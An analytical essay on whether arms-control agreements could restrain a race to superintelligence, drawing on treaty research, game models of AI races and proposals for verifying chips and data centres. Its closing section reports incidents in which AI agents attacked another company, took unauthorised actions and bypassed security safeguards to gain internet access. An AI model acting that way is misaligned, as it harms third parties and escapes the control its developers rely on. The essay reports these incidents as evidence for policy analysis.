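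The model also explains why a government with no weapons programme to hide might turn inspectors away. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that had concealed the weapons programmes, but that office also handled his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

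Coe and Vaynman believe there would have been no war without this trade-off. That is hard to accept in full, since they also describe an American government that wanted Saddam gone, and Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. But the case shows that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of an intention to cheat.

### When agreements should appear

Coe and Vaynman's theory makes predictions that a general appeal to human competitiveness does not. It predicts that rivals will limit weapons they can count from a distance, such as battleships and missile silos, but will fail to limit weapons that look like civilian goods unless they can find a form of inspection that reveals little. It also predicts that a ban on making nuclear bomb material will be easier to agree on than a ban on assembling the bombs, because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, while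 assembly could take place at many military bases.

Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships but failed to agree on aircraft or armies. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it feared that France would then stop trusting British promises of protection. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections itself. The two countries agreed once negotiators had narrowed the inspections and found a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

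These comparisons are the most persuasive part of the evidence. In the same years, the same governments agreed on one weapon and failed to agree on another. Differences in how hard it was to check compliance can explain those outcomes better than a desire for dominance, which would have been constant across both cases.

Coe and Vaynman also report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Their cases were therefore important, but the figure doesn't establish that the trade-off caused all of that spending, because they picked the cases themselves and other obstacles were present in every case.

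If Coe and Vaynman are even partly right, the rarity of arms control is poor evidence for the biological argument. The states in their model want only a larger share of whatever is in dispute, with no urge to dominate, and they still often fail to agree. A desire for superiority might make agreement harder still, but Coe and Vaynman point out that even a government with that desire should prefer to get superiority cheaply. If both sides expect a race to leave one of them ahead by five to three, they can agree to that ratio and save the expense of racing. They can't do this if both expect to win, so the overconfidence that Dominic Johnson found in his simulated crises may be a greater obstacle to agreement than the wish to be ahead.

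In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that meaningful arms control is "impossible" because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to overturn the existing order. But opposed aims make agreement harder without being enough to make it fail. In Coe and Vaynman's model, whatever one state gains in the dispute the other loses, yet both can benefit from an agreement because it spares them the cost of arming.

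Vaynman also argues in her book that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country, such as a change of leader or mass protests, makes its rivals less sure what to expect. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 6 without inspections and 2 with them, because it finds out sooner. A government that is 90 percent sure of being cheated should refuse either kind of agreement. If new leaders in the rival country lower that to 50 percent, an agreement with inspections is worth 0.5 on average (half of 3 minus half of 2), while one without them still loses 1.5.

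In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, but Reagan signed the missile treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev three months later. Upheaval can also destroy agreements, as it did in Japan in the 1930s, but Vaynman thinks that on average it helps. If so, governments can reach agreements without trusting each other, as long as they become less certain that they will be cheated.

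### How often arms races end in war

If states arm because they want to dominate, one might expect most arms races to end in war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published figures that seemed to confirm this. He examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that occurred during an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

However, Wallace had counted each world war many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. In 1983 Paul Diehl merged these pairs and measured military build-ups differently. He found that only about a quarter of the disputes in which both sides had been building up their forces ended in war, and that 10 of the 13 wars occurred without such a build-up. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made war more likely before 1945, but that the link largely disappeared afterwards.

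On these figures, the share of arms races that end in war could be anywhere from a quarter to four fifths. That range is probably too high, because all three scholars started from disputes and so left out any arms race that never led to a crisis. It is also hard to tell whether arming causes wars or governments arm because they see a war coming. The evidence supports concern about arms races, but not the belief that rivals who compete in weapons must eventually fight.

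### Why high compliance proves little

Defenders of treaties often point out that most states comply with most of them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to be a good example. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years and that no country built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

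In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a high rate of compliance with treaties is weak evidence of cooperation. Because states choose which treaties to join and what to put in them, states may promise only what they would have done anyway. Nearly every driver would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, but the limit would not make the roads safer. Downs and his colleagues proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

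This is known as the selection problem, and a hypothetical example shows how misleading it can be. Of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in some weapon and 20 want it. All 80 join a treaty against it. Half of the other 20 will build the weapon unless something stops them. If the treaty is useless, four of the 20 join, and membership doesn't change their chance of building it. If the treaty is useful, 12 join, and membership halves that chance.

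| | Useless treaty | Useful treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members with no interest in the weapon | 80, none build it | 80, none build it |
| Members that want the weapon | 4, of which 2 build it | 12, of which 3 build it |
| Non-members, all of which want the weapon | 16, of which 8 build it | 8, of which 4 build it |
| Share of members that comply | 98% | 97% |
| Countries that build the weapon | 10 | 7 |

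Only 2 percent of the useless treaty's members build the weapon, compared with 50 percent of non-members, so the treaty appears to have cut weapon-building by about 95 percent. The useful treaty prevents three countries from building the weapon, but its members comply slightly less often because it attracted countries that were tempted to cheat.

Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* provides direct evidence of this kind of sorting among the 109 states that could join a regional zone free of nuclear weapons. States were less likely to ratify if they were involved in military conflicts or had resources useful for a nuclear programme, conditions that might lead them to want a bomb.

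A treaty can still be useful if it only separates countries that would have complied anyway from those that would not. Kaplow (2015) argues that a country's combined choices about several related agreements reveal its intentions to others. If a government refuses every agreement against a weapon, its neighbours learn something about its intentions, even though none of those agreements has restrained it.

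### Comparing like with like

Researchers can correct for selection by comparing members with non-members that had similar reasons to want the weapon. In the example of the ineffective treaty above, half of the interested states build the weapon whether or not they are members, so the treaty's apparent benefit disappears.

In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances. They then matched members with non-members that had been about as likely to ratify, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated yearly probability was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for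 members.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's 2016 study is stronger evidence than a record of compliance, but it isn't proof. Matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference between treaty members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Few countries have ever built a bomb, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change the result. CSIS considers the 2016 study the most credible estimate so far, but concludes that statistics may never settle the question.

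Even so, the study is evidence against the view that states join treaties only when they have nothing to give up. Some governments probably gave up an option they would otherwise have pursued. Others may have kept a predecessor's promise because expelling the inspectors would have revealed their plans.

### What treaties achieve on average

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, studied treaties in general, not only those on weapons. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically, according to Hoffman's own summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They converted the results to a common scale and pooled them. Their plan, published beforehand as *International law's effects on health and its social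 determinants*, included comparisons by field and by type of enforcement, which makes it less likely that they selected those comparisons for their striking results.

Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. They found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour.

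These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a treaty will restrain AI, but they don't show that security treaties are useless. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the review team, acknowledge that many treaties may have had too little rigorous study. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow. Selection can make a treaty look worse than it is, as well as better. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, in which case members would have bad records even if the treaty did no harm.

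Outside trade and finance, enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues that deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat and so need stronger penalties.

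This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's model, which puts inspection at the centre of arms control, because inspection works in that model only if the other side can respond to what it finds. A country that catches its rival building forbidden missiles can build its own. Similarly, a country that loses sales because another breaks a trade agreement can raise tariffs in return. Governments have no comparable motive to respond when a foreign government mistreats children in its own country. A treaty between military rivals might therefore benefit more from transparency than the average treaty does, if the response comes in time to matter.

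Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signing than from ratification or entry into force. They think that negotiating and signing a treaty changes how governments behave, even before it binds them. Another possible explanation is that governments sign after they have already decided to change. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also seemed to have weaker effects, which gives some support to starting an AI agreement among the few countries that lead the field.

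### A low base rate is not impossibility

A sensible starting point for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. For an agreement in which major rivals give up something they value, that starting point should be low. However, Vaynman's comparison with war is a reason not to treat such an agreement as impossible. Wars between states are slightly rarer than arms control agreements, yet no government rules them out.

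Some arms control efforts have succeeded, but even a record of complete failure would not prove that agreement is impossible. If 50 attempts had all failed, each could still have had a 6 percent chance of success, because 50 failures in a row would then happen about one time in twenty (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045).

Small chances also add up. If rivals had a 2 percent chance of reaching an agreement each year, independent of earlier years, they would have a 45 percent chance of reaching one within 30 years. The odds are lower if the agreement has to come soon or has to last once it is signed. At the same yearly rate, the chance of reaching one within five years would be less than 10 percent.

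A forecaster should then adjust the starting figure for the features of the case. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that the most important features are how quickly a cheater could succeed, how closely inspectors would have to look, and what else they would see.

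## Game models of an AI race and its verification

No government has yet had to choose between building superintelligence and giving it up, so past treaties are only weak evidence of what a government would do. Game models help by showing which motives racing and restraint require. If players who care only about their own payoffs, and not about beating anyone, still race, then a race isn't evidence of a competitive disposition, and if those players sometimes hold back, restraint doesn't require altruism.

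### Racing without hatred

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so a weak team can beat a stronger one by choosing a lower safety level. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

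In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values building a successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity without hating its rivals. For example, if a company would go bankrupt by coming second, its owners will badly want to win even if they like their competitors.

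Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own, so each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Giving up safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit, and winning is worth *se* more than losing, where *s* is the safety level. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, giving up safety only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

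With μ still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity and more teams both make disaster more likely. So does knowledge of capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, cuts its precautions. But these teams cannot make agreements, so they can use what they learn only to race. The result may therefore not apply to treaty inspections, which would also reveal how far each side has got. Fudenberg and Koh modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard,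 and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace.

Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the option of not building the AI. In their model, some team always wins the race, and the teams choose only how carefully to build the AI. To learn whether any team would stay out, we need a game that includes that choice.

### When holding back pays

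In a simple example with invented numbers, two governments each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back, and each cares only about its own outcome. Winning is worth 100, losing 20, and a catastrophe 0. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each gets 60. If both hold back, each also gets 60, but a 2 percent risk of catastrophe from some other source lowers the expected value to 58.8. The example assumes that racing is no more dangerous when both governments race than when only one does.

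| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Race while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival holds back | Race against a racer | Hold back against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 58.8 | 48 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 58.8 | 30 | 10 |
| 80% | 20 | 58.8 | 12 | 4 |

At a risk of 20 percent, racing gives a government a higher payoff whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both governments race and get 48 each, although they would get 58.8 each if both held back. Above a risk of about 41 percent, the game becomes a stag hunt, because racing alone brings less than mutual restraint. At 50 percent, for example, racing alone brings 50, and a government needs to be about 69 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At a risk of 80 percent, it needs to be only 17 percent sure.

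In other models too, whether players race depends on the risks and downsides. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race forever if the risk is low but don't race if it is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also considers the possibility that the downsides of a race outweigh the benefits of winning it, and argues that self-interest could then lead states to a moratorium.

Now suppose the governments are competitive, and each subtracts *w* times its rival's payoff from its own. At a risk of 50 percent, mutual restraint is worth 58.8 − 58.8*w* and racing alone is worth 50 − 10*w*. Restraint remains the best reply to restraint while *w* is below about 0.18. At a risk of 80 percent, it does so while *w* is below about 0.71. (In the earlier stag hunt *w* multiplied a player's lead over the other. On that scale these limits would be about 0.22 and 2.4.)

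To use this game, proponents of the biological argument would have to measure how much weight leaders put on a rival's loss and how dangerous those leaders think superintelligence is. If leaders put the risk below 41 percent, they will race even with a *w* of zero, so competitiveness isn't needed to explain the race. They would stop only if they had some goodwill toward each other. At a risk of 20 percent, for example, each leader would have to value the rival's payoff about half as much as their own. If leaders put the risk above 41 percent, competitiveness could make them race, but only if it exceeds a limit that rises with the risk they perceive.

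A government would need a very high *w* to start a race at a risk of 80 percent against a rival that was holding back. At a *w* of 0.2, losing is worth 20 − 100*w* = 0, so the government already considers losing as bad as a catastrophe that kills everyone. The *w* needed to start the race is more than three times as large. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but put them outside the scope of their paper.

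Nobody has measured *w* in national leaders. The experienced negotiators who rejected low offers in the ultimatum game may have wanted fair treatment. Even if one of them turned down 20 out of 100 purely to keep the other player from gaining, that choice would require only a *w* just above 0.25. A *w* of that size would make restraint fail at a risk of 50 percent but not at 80 percent.

The limits also depend on the invented value of the prize. If winning were worth 200, racing alone would be worthwhile until the risk reached about 71 percent. A pessimist who thinks leaders expect enormous gains from superintelligence therefore has a good argument, but it rests on those expected gains and would apply even to leaders with no competitive urge.

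### People who race and people with reason to

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against proposals that the United States race for superintelligence as it once raced for the atomic bomb. They accept two assumptions behind these proposals: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake.

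An AI that could defeat a nuclear power would have to prevent that country from retaliating. China or Russia would see such a project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was done. If they could steal the results instead, the United States would gain little from the race. If the project succeeded, losing control of an AI stronger than any army would be fatal, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even an AI that obeyed its owners would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

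Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

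The argument is strong against anyone who holds both assumptions, but it depends mostly on the large gap between 10 and 2. A government that felt confident of controlling its AI and deterring an attack on it would value racing alone much more highly. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will race.

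They also suggest that two states could build considerable trust in each other just by showing that they are rational. This seems too optimistic, because each would also need evidence of what the other intends.

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what they have reason to do. If champions are playing chess but all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city cannot tell which by seeing that other cities are pulling.

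Grace had made a similar case in TIME in 2023, arguing that advanced AI might itself win the race, in which case rushing would be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint and that he could sprint more safely than Bob. She listed things that decide which game people are in, such as how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

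Her distinction matters for the biological argument because proponents often cite the speed of AI development as proof that competition leaves no choice. The speed is evidence only of what developers believe, and they may be wrong about their own interests. Developers who are wrong still race, though, so the distinction gives a reason for hope only if someone can persuade them that they are wrong. It is also a reason to be careful with talk of a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

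In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace asks what stops the heads of the leading AI companies from agreeing to pause, given their wealth and talent, and why they could not approach China's leader as well. One answer is that neither side can tell from a phone call what the other is doing in its data centres. But she is right that people tend to say coordination is hard without explaining why.

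### The case that states race anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competitors deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so on average. In this model, a greater risk of catastrophe enlarges the region instead of deterring competitors.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this idea to the United States and China. In its account, both governments know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Extinction would affect everyone, but only the winner would gain supremacy, so each government treats the danger as unavoidable and tries to win.

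That reasoning is sound if the rival is certain to race. In the worked example at 80 percent risk, racing against a racer is worth 12 and holding back is worth 4, or nothing if defeat is as bad as extinction. But racing is the best reply to racing in any stag hunt. If the rival holds back, a government still does better by holding back too, which is worth 58.8, than by racing, which is worth 20. Making defeat as bad as extinction means that a government must be 24 percent confident that its rival will hold back, up from 17 percent, before holding back is the better choice. At a risk of 50 percent, the required confidence rises from 69 to 77 percent. The pessimists would have to show that governments can't become that confident.

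Another pessimistic model assumes competitiveness from the start. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ works much like *w*. A country that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival does not, so both cut safety to the minimum. This result follows quickly because the formula leaves out the danger of catastrophe. The justification for the omission is that defeat is an immediate danger and catastrophe a distant one. Some officials may think this way, but their thinking would change if they came to see catastrophe as near.

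Danger can also undermine an agreement. Suppose that a race by one country carries a 20 percent risk of disaster and a race by two carries 80 percent. A country whose rival is racing then gets a payoff of 16 by holding back and 12 by joining in, so it holds back and the rival takes the prize. Each country therefore wants to race while the other is deterred from following. A threat to resume development if the other side cheats is not believable, because carrying it out would leave the country that made it worse off.

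*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers one remedy, which is to make the winner share the prize. In the worked example at 20 percent risk, racing alone is no longer worthwhile if the winner has to hand over more than 26.5 of its prize of 100. Companies could sign contracts to share the prize, and courts could enforce them. This remedy is much less promising for governments, because a state with supremacy over all others could refuse to share.

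### A treaty between selfish rivals

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out what it would take to keep a pause going when each side would like to cheat. The model starts with a leading country six months ahead of a follower. At first the follower gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, which spread abroad. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

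The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries keep a pause, each gets 2.5, and if they race, each gets 1. A country that cheats without being discovered gets 3.2, and the country that kept the pause gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheater gets 1. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, which is no better than complying once *p* reaches 32 percent.

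Each country gains 1.5 from the pause and will spend no more than that on monitoring. At that level of spending, inspectors need about 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance of finding a secret programme. The follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, so the agreement can hold.

During the pause, however, both countries keep installing chips for other purposes. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later will run faster. After one year of the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months when the pause has lasted 18.9 months. From then on, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed the pause's value to the countries, even though neither has visibly gained on the other.

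| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause cannot start |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause cannot start |

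Cooperation is possible in this game even though neither country is altruistic, and it can survive some competitiveness. If each country subtracts 0.1 times the other's payoff from its own, the same formulas allow the pause to last until about month 10. If that weight exceeds about 0.22, the pause cannot start. Greater competitiveness among leaders would therefore shorten the pause, or require cheaper inspections, before it ruled out an agreement.

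Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so the countries could fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. The game counts the money spent on monitoring but not the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. It also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, although in Gan's simulation a follower that overtakes a paused leader still reaches the final level of capability second.

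A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The more serious problem is that a country that miscalculated and cheated anyway would get away with it 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for. A 68 percent chance of escaping discovery might be tolerable if the danger is losing a lead, but not if one secret project could kill everyone.

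Gan's results also suggest that greater danger does not always make restraint easier. When he sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent, as in the scenario his model draws on, the leader would at first rather wait than race, even if its rival cheats. Its threat to resume racing becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The pause can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

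The scenario includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is far longer than any period in the table. But the time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. If a treaty also stopped countries from adding chips, a secret programme would take as long in the fifth year as in the first. Giving up new chips would be a much larger sacrifice, because ordinary customers use the same chips.

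### How AI differs from earlier weapons

Many sceptics accept that states have limited battleships and missiles but think AI is too different for those precedents to apply. One supposed difference is that superintelligence would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence, and so remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes, and others who expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

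If Fearon is right, winning is worth less than racers suppose. In the worked example at 20 percent risk, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the value of winning falls below 73.5. But governments act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Governments also have trouble knowing who is ahead. Officials can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise, so two governments may both expect to win.

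AI also has civilian uses, unlike a nuclear warhead. Following the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Katzke and Futerman ask how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. By these standards, they think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. They are much more hopeful about one limited to superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and no economy depends on it yet.

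The second half of that argument is less convincing. Companies would approach superintelligence through a series of commercial products, using the same chips and staff. Each product would become part of the economy before the next one arrived, and inspectors would have to decide which was too advanced. Limiting the size of training runs, in which developers use large numbers of chips to create a model, would give inspectors something to measure. Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms could shrink the runs needed, or developers could spread them over many sites, either of which would make control harder.

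Speed is probably the greatest difference between an AI race and earlier arms races. A battleship took years to build, but in Gan's model a follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Coe and Vaynman's work implies that inspections must be very close if a cheat can acquire a weapon that quickly. However, Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI, unlike any earlier weapon, might help monitor agreements and let countries make binding commitments.

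The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, gives less weight to the differences. He draws parallels with the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. He also lists physical limits on the race, including the number of advanced chip factories, the machines that equip them and the supply of electricity, and inspectors could start with these.

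### Checking chips and data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways governments could check compliance with an AI treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, published the report and wants such a treaty, but Scher and Thiergart are frank about the gaps in verification. They assume that any state that cheated would be rich and skilful.

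Verification would begin with finding the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres straight away, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Later, they could locate each chip by timing the signals it exchanges with servers around the world. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, because few companies can make the chips.

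Inspectors who know where the chips are would still need to check what they are being used for. A data centre could keep records of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample on machines that both sides trust. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but it would be of little use in a large training run. A third proposal is to attach a secure processor to each chip, which would record the chip's activity and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it.

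In November 2024 most of these methods still needed years of research, and Scher and Thiergart thought that more intrusive inspections could often replace them. A treaty that started soon would therefore depend on letting foreign inspectors into data centres, where the fear of exposing secrets is greatest. Inspectors could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, which needs no new technology and can reveal almost any kind of violation.

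Distributed training seriously weakens verification. A developer able to link many small sites could split a forbidden training run among clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small data centres as well as giant ones. Better algorithms cause a similar problem, because a limit on computing power that is safe one year may allow a dangerous model a few years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

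## What governments, companies and publics have done about AI

The United States and China have not yet agreed to any limit on AI that inspectors could check. But their actions since 2024, and those of the leading companies, are useful evidence of why they race to develop AI, because different motives predict different conduct. We would expect people who race because they want to dominate to keep racing even after they come to see AI as dangerous. If they are responding to incentives, they should slow down when they would lose little by it or when rules also bind their competitors. If they race because they distrust each other, they should say they would hold back if they could be sure the others would too. If they race because they think the risk is small, frightening events should change their behaviour.

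### Pledges and pauses by companies

In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but according to an opinion article, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, they move these thresholds for fear of losing their competitive advantage.

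Incentives can explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge, even if the biological argument is wrong. The pledge bound only Anthropic, so keeping it could have meant falling behind its competitors. Managers with no urge to win would face the same problem if they needed customers and investors. The exception for a company with a large lead also fits this explanation, because such a company would lose much less by pausing. A treaty would change these incentives by binding competitors too.

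Over the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI paused some of its training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic then became the second leading company to disclose a pause. Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

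In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position.

Beliefs about the risk best explain the timing of these pauses. The companies' leaders were as competitive in September as in the spring, but they had seen their own systems break into places they weren't authorized to enter. The incidents also changed the companies' incentives, since a company whose software attacks other businesses can expect lawsuits and new laws.

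On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

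The 14-day waiting period is a small step. If a leading model lasts three or four months before a better one replaces it, as Eric Schmidt told the museum audience, the wait would add at most 12 to 16 percent to each cycle. Anthropic can also keep using its older models for research in the meantime. The six-week delay is only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 other employees, and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

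Some observers suspect commercial motives. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and UA.News called the timing of the essay sensitive. In June, Anthropic had called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University, noted that month that the company had reportedly filed for its share offering only days before the call. A reputation for safety may well be worth money, and rules that slow everyone suit a company that is already ahead. But delaying its own next model gives Anthropic's competitors a chance to gain on it, which is hard to explain by commercial motives alone.

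Voluntary pauses are weak evidence that a treaty could work. They last weeks, while a treaty on superintelligence would have to last decades. A company that pauses chooses when to start and stop, decides what counts as training, and can resume as soon as a rival gets too close. Most importantly, it does not have to trust a foreign government with its country's safety. If a competitor takes advantage of the pause, the company loses sales but can still appeal to legislators and courts.

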